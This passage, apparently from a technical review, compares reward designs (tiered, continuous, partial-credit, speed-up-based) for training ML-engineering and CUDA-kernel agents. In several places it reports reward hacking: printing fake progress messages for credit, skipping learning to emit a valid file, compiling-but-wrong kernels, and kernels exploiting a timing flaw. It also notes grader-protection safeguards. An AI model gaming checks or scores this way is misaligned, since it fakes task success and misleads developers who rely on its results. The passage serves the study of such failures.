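| 14B | None | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14B | Gold only | 17 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 14B | Tiered | 17 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 30B | None | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 30B | Gold only | 19 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 30B | Tiered | 22 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The tiered models lead by two, one and three competitions. Zhou and colleagues report no error bars, and they evaluated at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word. This makes a run more repeatable, but it doesn't show how much a slightly different training run would change the result. In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own trained 30B model three times on the same 22 competitions, and its any-medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage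 points, or nearly two competitions. Across the three model sizes, the tiered models won 16 medals in 66 attempts, and the models they were compared with won 10 in 66. The gap is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 if the attempts were independent, so the results favour tiers only weakly.

Zhou and colleagues write that the gold-only models "regress significantly". The gold-only models do worse than the tiered models, but their any-medal rates match those of the untrained models at every size. At 14B, the gold-only model also beat the median in seven competitions, and the tiered model did so in six. The paper's figures for the untrained 14B model are inconsistent, as they list one bronze, one silver and four golds but only four medals in total. If the true total is six, training with tiers made the 14B model worse.

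A bigger problem is that the gold-only reward removed the credit for validity along with the lower tiers. At 30B, the tiered model produced a valid submission in all 22 competitions and the gold-only model in 19. If the tiered model won medals in the three competitions where the gold-only model had no valid submission, those medals alone would account for its lead. Validity explains the 14B gap less easily, since both models had 17 valid submissions, but that gap is only one competition. A cleaner test would have kept the 0.1 for format and the 0.3 for validity, and given the remaining 0.6 only for gold.

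Invalid submissions also complicate the results on MLE-Dojo, where Zhou and colleagues measured HumanRank on 62 further competitions. With one agent program, training with tiers raised the 30B model's score from 29.1 to 38.6. With another, AIDE, the score rose only from 26.0 to 28.7, while the share of valid submissions rose from 59.7% to 77.4%. If invalid submissions count as zero, the average score of a valid submission under AIDE fell from 44 to 37 after training. This suggests that the gain under AIDE came from producing a gradable file more often. It doesn't prove that the models the agent built got worse, because the extra valid submissions may have come from harder competitions.

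Zhou and colleagues did not try a continuous score, although their graders already output the raw score and the cutoffs, which are enough to compute one. The SandMLE experiment is therefore evidence for giving some credit below gold, but it doesn't show whether giving that credit in steps is better than giving it continuously. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a continuous reward on MLE-bench, taking the raw metric where it is bounded and the leaderboard percentile elsewhere.

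### Groups without a gold

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gold-only result to agents rarely reaching gold through initial exploration. They don't discuss a more specific problem, which was described earlier for validity credit. When no rollout in a group wins gold, only the format term can vary, so the update trains only format.

Suppose four rollouts all miss gold. Three use the reasoning tags correctly in all 20 steps, and the fourth omits them in one. The rewards are 0.100 for the first three and 0.095 for the fourth, which gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. Even if the fourth rollout won silver and the others crashed, training would make the crashes more probable and the silver less probable, and lowering the format weight wouldn't change that.

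*GDPO* (2026) describes a related loss of information in GRPO, where total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2. It proposes normalizing each reward term separately before adding them up. If developers apply the reward weights after normalizing, a missing tag would count for much less than a gold medal elsewhere in the batch. But the method finishes by rescaling the advantages across the whole batch, so a batch with no golds would still train the model only on format.

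It is unclear how often this happened in SandMLE, because Zhou and colleagues give no gold rate for the training tasks. It would be common on real competitions, since Ko and colleagues saw no golds on 12 of their 17 tasks. Some of SandMLE's groups probably did contain a gold, because the 30B gold-only model went from 15 valid submissions to 19 without separate credit for validity. Winning gold requires a valid file, so even a few golds would teach the agent to produce one. Better formatting might also have prevented some failures, and a change of four competitions could partly be luck.

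The tiered reward has the same weakness whenever all four rollouts reach the same level, but that should happen less often. The 30B model's average training reward peaked at about 0.67, between the totals for median and bronze, so it was still far below the maximum when training ended.

### Paying for improvement

Nobody appears to have repeated the gold-only comparison, but other groups have trained machine learning agents with rewards that also depend on the previous submission. Cai and colleagues do this with a continuous score in AceGRPO, a method that trains on single steps instead of whole rollouts. Each step starts from a saved state with no code, a broken program or a working one. The model proposes eight versions of the next program, and GRPO compares them.

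The reward combines the new program's HumanRank score $s$ with its improvement over the previous score $s_p$. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,s + \alpha \max\left(0, \frac{s-s_p}{1-s_p}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is normally 0.3, and an invalid submission earns 0. The fraction measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the new program covers. If the previous program scored 0.8, a new score of 0.9 covers half of that distance and earns a reward of 0.78, while an unchanged score earns 0.56. A change that will either reach 0.9 or crash is therefore better on average than leaving the program alone if it succeeds more than 72% of the time. With $\alpha = 0$, where the reward is just HumanRank, it would have to succeed more than 89% of the time.

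Cai and colleagues tested three values of $\alpha$ for 200 training steps each.

| Setting | HumanRank (out of 100) | Any medal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8 | 27.3% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 46.5 | 19.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 59.4 | 37.3% |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 51.7 | 29.6% |

With $\alpha = 0$, the model ended up slightly worse at what the reward measured. The drop could be noise, since the untrained model's medal rate had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three evaluations. The gap of nearly 18 points between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ is harder to dismiss as noise, even with only one training run reported for each. Cai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only absolute quality gives the agent too little pressure to refine its work.

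The improvement term could produce that effect in two ways. First, it makes the reward rise more steeply above the previous score, which can change the advantages when a group contains an improvement alongside a decline or a crash. If all eight programs improve on the previous score, the reward is still a linear function of HumanRank, so the advantages stay the same. Second, AceGRPO chooses which saved states to train on based on the average and spread of their recent rewards, so changing $\alpha$ also changes the agent's training tasks. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

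*MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) combines an improvement term with medal tiers. It rewards each experiment as soon as the result arrives, and the reward applies to all the decisions the agent made since the previous result.

| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error caused by the agent | −1.0 |
| No gradable submission | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 |
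| Gold | 2.0 |

A valid submission earns another 0.2 if it beats the previous valid one and loses 0.2 if it is worse. Du and colleagues use the reward directly as the advantage instead of comparing rollouts in a group, so they don't lose the training signal when all rollouts get the same reward. The zero point then matters, because training discourages anything with a negative reward. An experiment that moves the agent from the 10th percentile to just below bronze earns −0.2, so training makes those decisions less likely, though less strongly than after a crash. That would be harsh for a weak agent, but theirs already won medals in 62.1% of attempts before this stage of training.

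The weights also encourage more risk than SandMLE's do. In the earlier choice between keeping silver and trying a change that leads to gold or to no medal, trying the change has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than 58% of the time, ignoring the improvement term, compared with 83% under SandMLE's weights. The improvement term encourages caution, though, because a tiny gain earns the same 0.2 as a large one within the same tier.

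On MLE-bench-Lite, training with the full reward produced an any-medal rate of 72.7%, compared with 66.7% without the improvement term. Each figure averages three evaluations, and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the evidence that the term helps is suggestive at best. Du and colleagues also tried ordinary GRPO on whole rollouts, which reached 56.1%, below the model they started from. That version changed both when the reward was given and how training converted it into an advantage, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone.

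## Training on the raw held-out score

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained agents directly on a continuous score, an approach the SandMLE experiment left out. The reward was the number the MLE-bench grader returns, without conversion to medals or percentiles. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of 12 MLE-bench competitions. Training used PPO and took one to three days per task on eight GPUs.

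Rollouts in this set-up are short. The model writes a few-sentence plan and a single Python program, the program runs and saves its predictions, and the grader scores them. In half of the rollouts, the prompt includes an earlier solution for the model to improve.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code, or a crash while importing packages | −10 |
| Crash after loading the data (two steps completed) | −9.8 |
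| All seven steps completed, but no valid submission | −9.3 |
| Valid submission with an accuracy of 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Valid submission with an error of 0.404 | −0.404 |

A failed program starts at −10 and gains 0.1 for each of up to seven completed steps. A valid submission earns its actual score, with the sign flipped if lower scores are better. Yang and colleagues say these scores generally fall between −1 and 1, but an error measured in raw units can be much larger. On one of their tasks, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B, prompted through AIDE, had an average error of 11.48. A valid submission with that error would earn −11.48, less than a program that crashes.

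### Why a continuous score can still be sparse

A raw score exists only if the program runs to the end. Without partial credit, a program that can't load the data gets the same reward as one that trains a good model and then saves its predictions in the wrong place.

Yang and colleagues kept only tasks on which the untrained model could produce a valid submission, which they note generally took about 128 samples. If one rollout in 128 produces a valid submission, a batch of 128 rollouts contains none 37% of the time. Without partial credit, every rollout in such a batch receives a reward of −10. PPO's value network learns to predict −10, so the advantages shrink towards zero and the model learns almost nothing. Early in training, the continuous score therefore works like a threshold reward for producing a valid submission.

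Partial credit gives the failed programs different rewards. Before each program runs, a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-3B inserts lines that print progress messages, such as "loaded data" or "trained model", after the corresponding steps. The training software searches the program's output for these messages and adds 0.1 to the reward for each one it finds. The seven messages cover importing packages, loading data, defining a model, reporting a training loss, finishing training, reporting a test loss and predicting the test labels. Programs that never compute a loss can print only five of them.

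If the model in training inserted the messages, it could earn credit by printing "trained model" without training anything. A frozen model doesn't learn from the reward, so training can't push it towards inserting false messages. Yang and colleagues say this largely prevents cheating but that an agent could still find a way around it. For example, a program that printed the messages itself would presumably earn the credit too, because the credit depends only on printed text. Such cheating would gain little, since all seven messages together are worth 0.7 and a valid submission usually adds about ten.

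With partial credit, the best solutions were 22.06% better on average than with plain PPO, though Yang and colleagues don't give an error bar for this figure. Without partial credit, one training run on a plant disease task never produced a valid submission, and they saw more runs like this than with it. A few failed runs could account for much of the average gain. If so, partial credit mainly helps the agent produce valid submissions, as SandMLE's credit for validity does.

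### Results on the 12 tasks

Yang and colleagues compare their small trained models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model from 2024, prompted through AIDE. They report that the trained models did better on 8 of the 12 tasks and were 22% better on average. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Better score | Untrained Qwen with AIDE | Claude with AIDE | Trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
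| Insults | Higher | 0.870 | None valid | 0.895 |
| Random acts of pizza | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 |
| Tweet sentiment | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Patent phrases | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |
| Spooky authors | Lower | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.404 |

The count of eight apparently leaves out the insult task, where Claude had no valid submission. Claude did better on the other three: patent phrases, essay scoring and plant disease.

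The comparison favours the trained model because the grader that supplied its training reward also supplied the final scores, using the same test answers. Those answers were hidden from the programs the agent wrote, but training had already selected for programs that scored well on them over thousands of rollouts. Yang and colleagues also report the best of 128 final samples as judged by the grader, whereas Claude had to choose a submission in each run without seeing its test score. With only eight samples, the trained model's best pizza score falls to 0.621, slightly below Claude's. Claude also had many attempts, though, since AIDE typically tried a few hundred solutions per run.

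A continuous score can reward improvements that don't earn a medal, as in the spooky author task. Training reached an error of 0.404, compared with 0.596 for the untrained model under AIDE. Both errors are above the bronze cutoff of 0.2938, so a medal reward would have been zero throughout that range.

Yang and colleagues also tried STaR, a method close to a threshold reward, on the pizza task. STaR samples many attempts, keeps those that score above a cutoff and trains the model to imitate them. Keeping the top half gave a score of 0.59 and a stricter filter gave 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the untrained model. The reported uncertainties are between 0.08 and 0.14, so neither result is a clear change. STaR also differs from PPO in how it collects attempts, so this is weak evidence about thresholds.

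### Rescaling the reward under PPO

Yang and colleagues tried normalizing the reward to a range of 0 to 1 and saw no significant difference. With GRPO, the invariance result would explain this, because shifting and rescaling every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. PPO has no groups, so the same argument does not apply to it without a further step.

With Yang and colleagues' settings, the advantage is roughly the final reward $R$ minus the second network's prediction $V$. Replace every reward by $aR + b$, with $a$ positive. Once the network has adjusted, it predicts $aV + b$, and the advantage becomes

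$$(aR + b) - (aV + b) = a(R - V)$$

The shift cancels, leaving the scale as a constant factor. Common training optimizers reduce the effect of this factor because they adjust their step size to the typical size of the updates. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* relies on this when it drops a constant factor from its update. Some PPO implementations also divide the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, which would remove the factor entirely for a model trained on one task.

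The invariance is only approximate, because the second network takes time to learn a new scale and Yang and colleagues limit how far its predictions can move in one update. PPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model, here 0.001 per unit of drift. On the original scale, a gain of 0.01 in score offsets ten units of drift. If the range from −10 to 1 were rescaled to 0 to 1, the same gain would offset less than one unit.

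Yang and colleagues don't publish figures for this comparison or say whether they rescaled the failure rewards or only the valid scores. Rescaling only the valid scores would not be a straight-line transformation of the whole reward, although a gap of about ten between success and failure would probably hide the difference. Their result is consistent with the invariance argument but isn't a close test of it, and it doesn't cover training one model on many tasks.

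### The bias towards fast experiments

On the pizza task, plain PPO settled on logistic regression, a simple model that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a random forest scored 0.65 and so earned a higher reward. The random forest took longer to run.

Yang and colleagues trace this to how the training system collects results. Many machines run programs in parallel, and the model learns from results as they arrive. If the agent writes program $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the program takes time $\Delta t_x$, the number of results in a period $T$ is about

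$$n_x \approx \frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x}$$

One of the better pizza programs scored 0.66 and took 115 seconds. If the agent is equally likely to write that program and a one-second program, the fast one returns 115 times as many results. Early in training, both have a positive advantage because most other attempts crash, so training reinforces the fast program far more often.

The duration-aware correction multiplies each update by the program's running time, which cancels the $\Delta t_x$ in the denominator. Yang and colleagues prove that the corrected updates point, on average, in the direction they would if every program took equally long. In practice, they also divide by the batch's average running time to keep the updates from becoming too large.

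Weighting programs by running time makes the updates noisier. Suppose a batch contains 127 programs that each took one second and one that took 115 seconds. The slow program carries 48% of the total weight, so a lucky or unlucky result from that run strongly affects the update.

With the correction, the best solutions were on average 3.85% better than those from plain PPO. The agent found slower methods such as gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent "stops favoring faster solutions", but their measurements show average running time still falling during training, which they explain by noting that high-performing programs tend to be fast.

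The failure penalty probably also contributes. Suppose the agent can keep the logistic regression, which scores 0.64, or write a random forest that scores 0.65 if it finishes and earns −9.7 if it times out. The random forest has the higher expected reward only if it fails less than about 0.1% of the time. If failures earned 0 instead, it could fail up to about 1.5% of the time and still come out ahead. Slow programs are more likely to time out, and the duration-aware correction doesn't change the size of the penalty.

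In their follow-up work on reward rates, Muhang Tian and Sherry Yang take the opposite approach and penalize running time. They multiply the running time by an estimate of the reward that good solutions earn per second, then subtract the result from the score. A script that crashed on its first line would then lose almost nothing for time and could outrank a genuine but slow attempt, so they penalize every failure as if it had run for the full time limit and add a penalty of 10. In their example from the spooky author task, ordinary training produced a program with an error of 0.727 in 13 seconds, while training with the time penalty produced one with an error of 0.469 in 5 seconds. Rewarding speed does not always reduce accuracy, at least when small models write simple programs.

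### Computing the metric instead of learning

In the tweet sentiment task, entrants pick out the phrase that expresses a tweet's positive, negative or neutral sentiment. The grader compares the predicted phrase with the correct one using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words the two share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. Yang and colleagues found that one agent settled on a program that never opened the training data. The program implemented the Jaccard formula, used it to compare each word of a test tweet with the whole tweet, and chose the highest-scoring word.

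The program printed in the paper always answers with the first word of the tweet. Each candidate word shares exactly one word with the tweet, so all of them have the same similarity, and Python resolves the tie by taking the first. The paper describes this as exploiting the evaluation metric, but it is a weak exploit. The program's main advantage must have been that it produced a valid file.

In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues (2025) link the shortcut to the difficulty of loading training data correctly. A program that skips the training data avoids that source of crashes, and any valid submission receives a reward about ten higher than a failed attempt at real machine learning. The agent can then settle on the first program that works.

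Partial credit helps only indirectly, by rewarding failed programs for getting as far as training a model, which may lead the agent to a working program. But a valid submission earns only its score, so a program that skips machine learning isn't penalized. The trained agent eventually reached 0.596 on this task. Yang and colleagues don't show the program behind that score, so it is unclear whether the program learned anything from the training data.

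### ML-Agent's reward module

Training one model on several tasks requires a common scale. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, built a reward module that converts errors, resource limits and scores into one number. Their agent works in steps, such as reading a file, editing a script or running it, and each step earns its own reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid action or error} \\ 0 & \text{valid action that edits nothing, or a corner case} \\ \dfrac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{m_{\text{best}} - m_{\text{init}}} & \text{successful edit} \end{cases}$$

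Here $m_t$ is the score before the edit and $m_{t+1}$ the score after it. The anchors are $m_{\text{init}}$, the score of the starting script, and $m_{\text{best}}$, the best score a human can achieve. Corner cases are failures such as running out of memory, which the module treats as outside the agent's control.

The edit rewards over a whole rollout sum to the total improvement divided by the distance between the anchors. This sum is the continuous normalized score of the final script, so an agent can't gain by breaking a script and then repairing it.

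The penalty for an error is as large as the reward for covering the entire distance between the starting script's score and the best human score. An edit that would cover 5% of that distance if it worked has a positive expected reward if its chance of causing an error is below 4.8%, so the agent can take much more risk than under a penalty of ten. A reward of zero for running out of memory also makes larger models less risky to try.

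The formula has no clipping, so close anchors are again a problem in the cactus competition, one of the training tasks. If its starting script scored 0.99 and the best human score is 1.0, an edit that lowered the score to 0.94 would earn a reward of −5, five times the penalty for an error.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on nine tasks, four from the older MLAgentBench benchmark and five from MLE-bench. They first trained the model to imitate 10,000 example rollouts from GPT-4o-mini. They then used PPO to train it on 10,000 states saved from those rollouts, with one new action per state. This takes much less compute than running whole rollouts, but the agent gets no credit for an edit that improves the score only several steps later. Every task starts from a script that already runs, which avoids much of the reward sparsity in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

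Removing the reward module lowered the average improvement over the starting script from 18.0% to 9.8% on three tasks seen in training, and from 15.9% to −1.7% on ten unseen tasks. Liu and colleagues also changed one part of the module at a time. The table shows the results, in percent, for four of the eight tasks they tested, and the mean over all eight.

| Reward | CIFAR-10 images | Whales | Leaf species | Tabular data | Mean of eight |
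|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full module | 33.8 | 72.9 | 13.9 | 0.2 | 19.5 |
| Yes-or-no reward for edits | 17.6 | 23.2 | 4.8 | −25.0 | 4.9 |
| No format reward | 11.0 | 2.8 | −30.3 | −12.5 | −1.0 |
| No special treatment of corner cases | 13.6 | 28.1 | 8.5 | −0.5 | 9.2 |

The yes-or-no version allows a direct comparison between a threshold and a continuous score, and the continuous score did better on all eight tasks. Liu and colleagues don't define the cutoff, but it was presumably any improvement over the previous script. Such a cutoff changes with each new script, so the reward should be much less sparse than one for winning a gold medal. Like MLExpert's improvement term, though, it rewards a tiny gain as much as a large one.

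Eight wins out of eight are less conclusive than they look because all eight compare the same two trained models. If one training run went badly by chance, it would lower that model's results on every task. The corner-case row suggests that chance could have a large effect. Liu and colleagues say corner cases are rare and that removing their special treatment has minimal impact, but in their results removing it lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, while the yes-or-no reward lowered them by 14.6.

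## CUDA Agent and the incentive to stop at the cutoff

In the ML-Agent experiment, the continuous score beat the yes-or-no reward on every task. An experiment with agents that speed up GPU code had the opposite result. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded one agent for passing two speed cutoffs and another in line with the measured speed-up, and the agent with the cutoffs wrote much faster code. On average, its code was also far faster than the top cutoff required, although speed beyond that cutoff earned no extra reward.

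A neural network runs on a graphics processor (GPU) as a series of small programs called kernels, each of which does an operation such as multiplying two matrices. Most researchers describe the network in a library such as PyTorch instead of writing kernels themselves. By default, PyTorch works in "eager" mode, running a ready-made kernel for each operation in turn. Between operations, the GPU writes the intermediate result to memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Engineers avoid these transfers by fusing several operations into one kernel. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, fuses operations automatically, but it follows fixed rules, so handwritten kernels can still be faster.

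Writing kernels is part of AI research engineering because faster kernels let a research group train more models on the same hardware. The work is slow and needs rare expertise. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) note in *Kevin* that it took two years to get an efficient version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, onto a new generation of GPUs. Kernel writing also suits reinforcement learning, since the raw score is a runtime and a grader can check correctness by comparing the kernel's output with the original program's. The usual test is KernelBench, which has 100 tasks with single operations (Level 1), 100 with short sequences of operations (Level 2) and 50 with whole network architectures (Level 3).

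### CUDA Agent's reward and safeguards

Dai and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used PPO to train Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, on 6,000 tasks. A language model created most of the tasks by stacking up to five PyTorch operations. In each rollout, the agent has up to 150 turns to write, compile, test, time and revise kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs.

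| Kernel | Reward |
|---|---|
| Incorrect output | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than eager mode | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both eager mode and torch.compile | 3 |

"5% faster" means the runtime is 5% shorter, so the kernel has to run at about 1.053 times the baseline's speed. The reward is tiered, and correctness accounts for half the range between the lowest and highest rewards.

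These cutoffs were close to the agent's level when training began, unlike gold medals. With the same tools, the untrained Seed1.6 solved 74.0% of KernelBench tasks correctly, beat eager mode on 43.6% and beat torch.compile on 27.2%. The two speed comparisons count any gain, without the 5% margin, but the three rates suggest that all four reward levels were common from the start.

Several safeguards protect the reward. File permissions stop the agent from editing the scripts that check and time its kernels. The software blocks calls to PyTorch's neural network functions, so the agent can't submit the original operations as its own work. The agent can't search the web. The timing script warms up the GPU, waits for all work to finish and averages repeated measurements. Dai and colleagues also removed training tasks whose output hardly depends on the input, because an agent could solve those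 without computing anything.

The correctness check compares outputs on five random inputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found five too few and used 1,000 in *CUDA-L1*. But more inputs would not catch an error in a kernel that Dai and colleagues showcase for speeding up a block of the image network ResNet. The kernel merges a normalization layer into the preceding step, but the printed code reads the layer's learned scale factor and never multiplies by it. That factor is 1 in a newly created layer, so the kernel passes, but its output would usually be wrong in a trained network.

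### Tiers against raw speed-up

For the comparison, Dai and colleagues replaced the tiers with the speed-up over torch.compile and kept the penalty for incorrect output:

$$r = \begin{cases} t_{\text{compile}} / t_{\text{gen}} & \text{if correct} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $t_{\text{gen}}$ is the runtime of the agent's kernel. The table gives the results on all 250 KernelBench tasks, including those for the other versions that Dai and colleagues trained. "Faster" is the share of tasks on which the kernel was correct and beat the baseline. The speed-ups are geometric means over correct kernels.

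| Version | Correct | Faster than eager | Faster than compile | Speed-up over eager | Speed-up over compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, tiered reward | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.60× | 2.11× |
| Raw speed-up reward | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.70× | 1.25× |
| No imitation stage | 95.6% | 82.0% | 49.8% | 1.56× | 1.05× |
| No pretraining of the value network | 98.6% | 85.0% | 50.9% | 1.49× | 1.00× |
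| One attempt, no tools or feedback | 77.1% | 43.5% | 14.1% | 0.89× | 0.69× |

The two rewards produced almost the same share of correct kernels, but the tiered agent beat torch.compile on 242 tasks, while the speed-up agent beat it on 151. This comparison favours the tiered agent, because its reward is close to a count of kernels that beat the baseline. Measured speed-up is more independent of that reward, and the tiered agent also leads on it, by 2.11 to 1.25.

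The speed-up agent learned to maximize an ordinary mean, but even those columns report geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values. Suppose one agent doubles the speed on each of ten tasks, and another gains nothing on nine and reaches 20× on the tenth. The first has a higher geometric mean (2.0 against 1.35) but a lower ordinary mean (2.0 against 2.9). Dai and colleagues don't report ordinary means, so the speed-up agent may have done better at its own objective. That would still count against the reward, since few developers want one very large gain and nine kernels that are no faster.

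The table has no error bars and apparently one training run per row. The two versions missing a training stage collapsed, and their rows come from the last check before the collapse. At 1.25×, the speed-up agent is closer to those collapsed runs than to the full system. Dai and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the training settings for a reward with a much wider range, so poor tuning could explain part of the gap.

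### Outliers, easy kernels and noisy timings

Dai and colleagues say that raw speed-up is prone to outliers and biased towards easy kernels, and that runtime ratios are noisy. Three of their showcase kernels, all from KernelBench, illustrate the first two problems.

The reference program for one Level 1 task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix. It builds the full 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros, and does a complete matrix multiplication. The agent's kernel instead multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and runs 73 times as fast as torch.compile. Li and colleagues' agent found the same shortcut. A Level 2 kernel achieves a 24-fold speedup by summing a weight matrix before a multiplication instead of summing the result afterwards. The ResNet block is much harder, and the agent had to combine several techniques, including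 fused library calls and lower-precision arithmetic, to achieve a 3.6-fold speedup.

| Kernel | Tiered | Raw speed-up | Clipped at 3 | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed as torch.compile | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Slightly past the cutoff | 3 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| ResNet block | 3 | 3.59 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| Multiply and sum | 3 | 24.04 | 3.00 | 3.18 |
| Diagonal matrix | 3 | 73.31 | 3.00 | 4.29 |

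(The first row assumes the kernel beats eager mode by more than 5%.) Raw speed-up rewards the simplest trick twenty times as much as the most elaborate engineering. With PPO, larger rewards generally produce larger updates, so tasks with inefficient reference programs can dominate training.

The raw reward also gives little incentive to move from matching torch.compile to just beating it, the step that most affects the faster-than-compile rate. Suppose an agent's kernel matches torch.compile, and the agent is considering a change that will either make it 1.06 times as fast or break it. The change raises the expected reward under the tiers if it works more than 75% of the time, but under raw speed-up it has to work more than 97% of the time. For a change that would double the speed, the raw reward requires a success rate of only 67%, so it encourages more risk than the tiers do.

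The argument about noise holds only for kernels far from a cutoff. A timing error of 2% changes the raw reward of the 73× kernel by about 1.5, which is more than the difference between matching torch.compile and doubling its speed, but it doesn't change the tiered reward. Close to a cutoff, tiers amplify noise, as medals do. If timings vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a kernel that is truly 4% faster than torch.compile gets the top reward 31% of the time, and each of those lucky measurements adds a full point to its reward. The same noise changes its raw speed-up by about 0.02.

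### The continuous rewards left out of the comparison

Raw speed-up is the continuous reward most vulnerable to these problems. If the reward is the logarithm of the speed-up, a 2% timing error changes it by about 0.02 at any speed, and the diagonal kernel's reward is 3.4 times the ResNet block's instead of 20 times. Clipping the speed-up makes the two rewards equal. Dai and colleagues did not test a logarithmic or clipped reward.

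*DRTriton* (2026) provides the missing test of the logarithm, but on a far smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It compares speed rewards for kernels written in Triton, a Python-like alternative to CUDA. The power rewards raise the speed-up to an exponent, so an exponent of 1 gives the raw speed-up and smaller exponents compress large values. These are the results on Level 1 of KernelBench.

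| Speed reward | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 42.3% | 18.6% |
| Exponent 0.25 | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| Exponent 0.50 | 30.9% | 5.2% |
| Exponent 0.75 | 30.9% | 2.1% |
| Exponent 1 | 32.0% | 3.1% |

The percentages fit a test set of 97 tasks, which would mean 18 faster kernels with the logarithm and 3 with the raw speed-up. Each row seems to be a single training run, but the steady improvement as the reward becomes more compressed makes luck a less likely explanation. If the same holds for large models, much of the gap in CUDA Agent's comparison may come from the continuous reward being uncompressed, rather than from it being continuous.

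Another option is to normalize each task by its best known result, for example by dividing the log speed-up by the log of the best known speed-up. The 73× kernel and the 3.6× kernel would then both earn about 1 if nobody had beaten them. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) describes its training reward as normalized per task, but it normalizes only by the baseline time, which gives the ordinary speed-up. Normalizing by the best known result would address the bias towards easy kernels most directly, but it has not been tested against CUDA Agent's tiers.

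Later kernel-training papers have mostly kept continuous rewards in some compressed form. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up and caps it at 4, or 16×, to stop outliers from dominating. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) squares the logarithm:

$$r_{\text{perf}} = \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\ 1.5\right)$$

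for a speed-up $s$ of at least 1. A gain of 5% earns about 0.002, doubling the speed earns 0.375, and quadrupling it reaches the cap of 1.5. CUDA Agent's tiers do the reverse, paying a full point for the first 5% over torch.compile and nothing for the rest. *AMDKernelVault* reports that changing the cap made little difference, but its typical speed-ups were well below the cap anyway.

*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speedup to guide a search rather than to train a model. It describes doubling the speed of a well-tuned kernel as arguably harder than speeding up an untuned one 50-fold. The logarithm only partly corrects for this, since the 50-fold gain still scores 5.6 times as high as the doubling.

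### Kernel agents trained on continuous speed-ups

Baronio and colleagues' Kevin was an early kernel-writing agent trained on a continuous reward. A correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speed-up over eager mode, and an incorrect one earns nothing. When they also tried rewarding code just for compiling, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. Credit for valid output helped the machine learning agents in earlier cases, so whether it helps probably depends on how easily an agent can earn it without doing the rest of the task.

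They trained one model to write each kernel in a single attempt. Its reward levelled off after 50 steps, and its correct kernels were not very fast. They attribute this to the model favouring correctness over risky approaches. That preference makes sense under the reward formula, which gives 1.3 to a correct kernel that matches eager mode. A rewrite that would reach 1.5× earns 1.8 if it works, so it has to work at least 72% of the time to be worth trying.

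A second model, trained with the same scores, could revise its kernel over four turns. The reward for each turn included a discounted share of the scores of later turns, so a broken or slow kernel still earned some reward if it led to a fast one. Given sixteen attempts per task, each with eight turns, both models beat eager mode on 43 of 100 test tasks. The multi-turn model reached 1.5× on 20 tasks and had an average best speed-up of 1.10×, compared with 16 tasks and 0.85× for the single-attempt model. How far a model exceeded the baseline therefore depended on more than how its kernels were scored, although a difference of four tasks is small.

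To deal with noise, Li and colleagues tested each candidate kernel on a dedicated GPU for 30 minutes, alternating it with the reference in random order. They discarded inconsistent measurements, took a median and repeated any suspiciously large speed-up on another GPU. They also normalized the rewards and clipped them at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so that no single result would dominate. Some large speed-ups were fake, and in an early version 82 of 250 kernels exploited a flaw in the timing code. *MusaCoder* (2026) treats abnormally large speed-ups as failures for the same reason.

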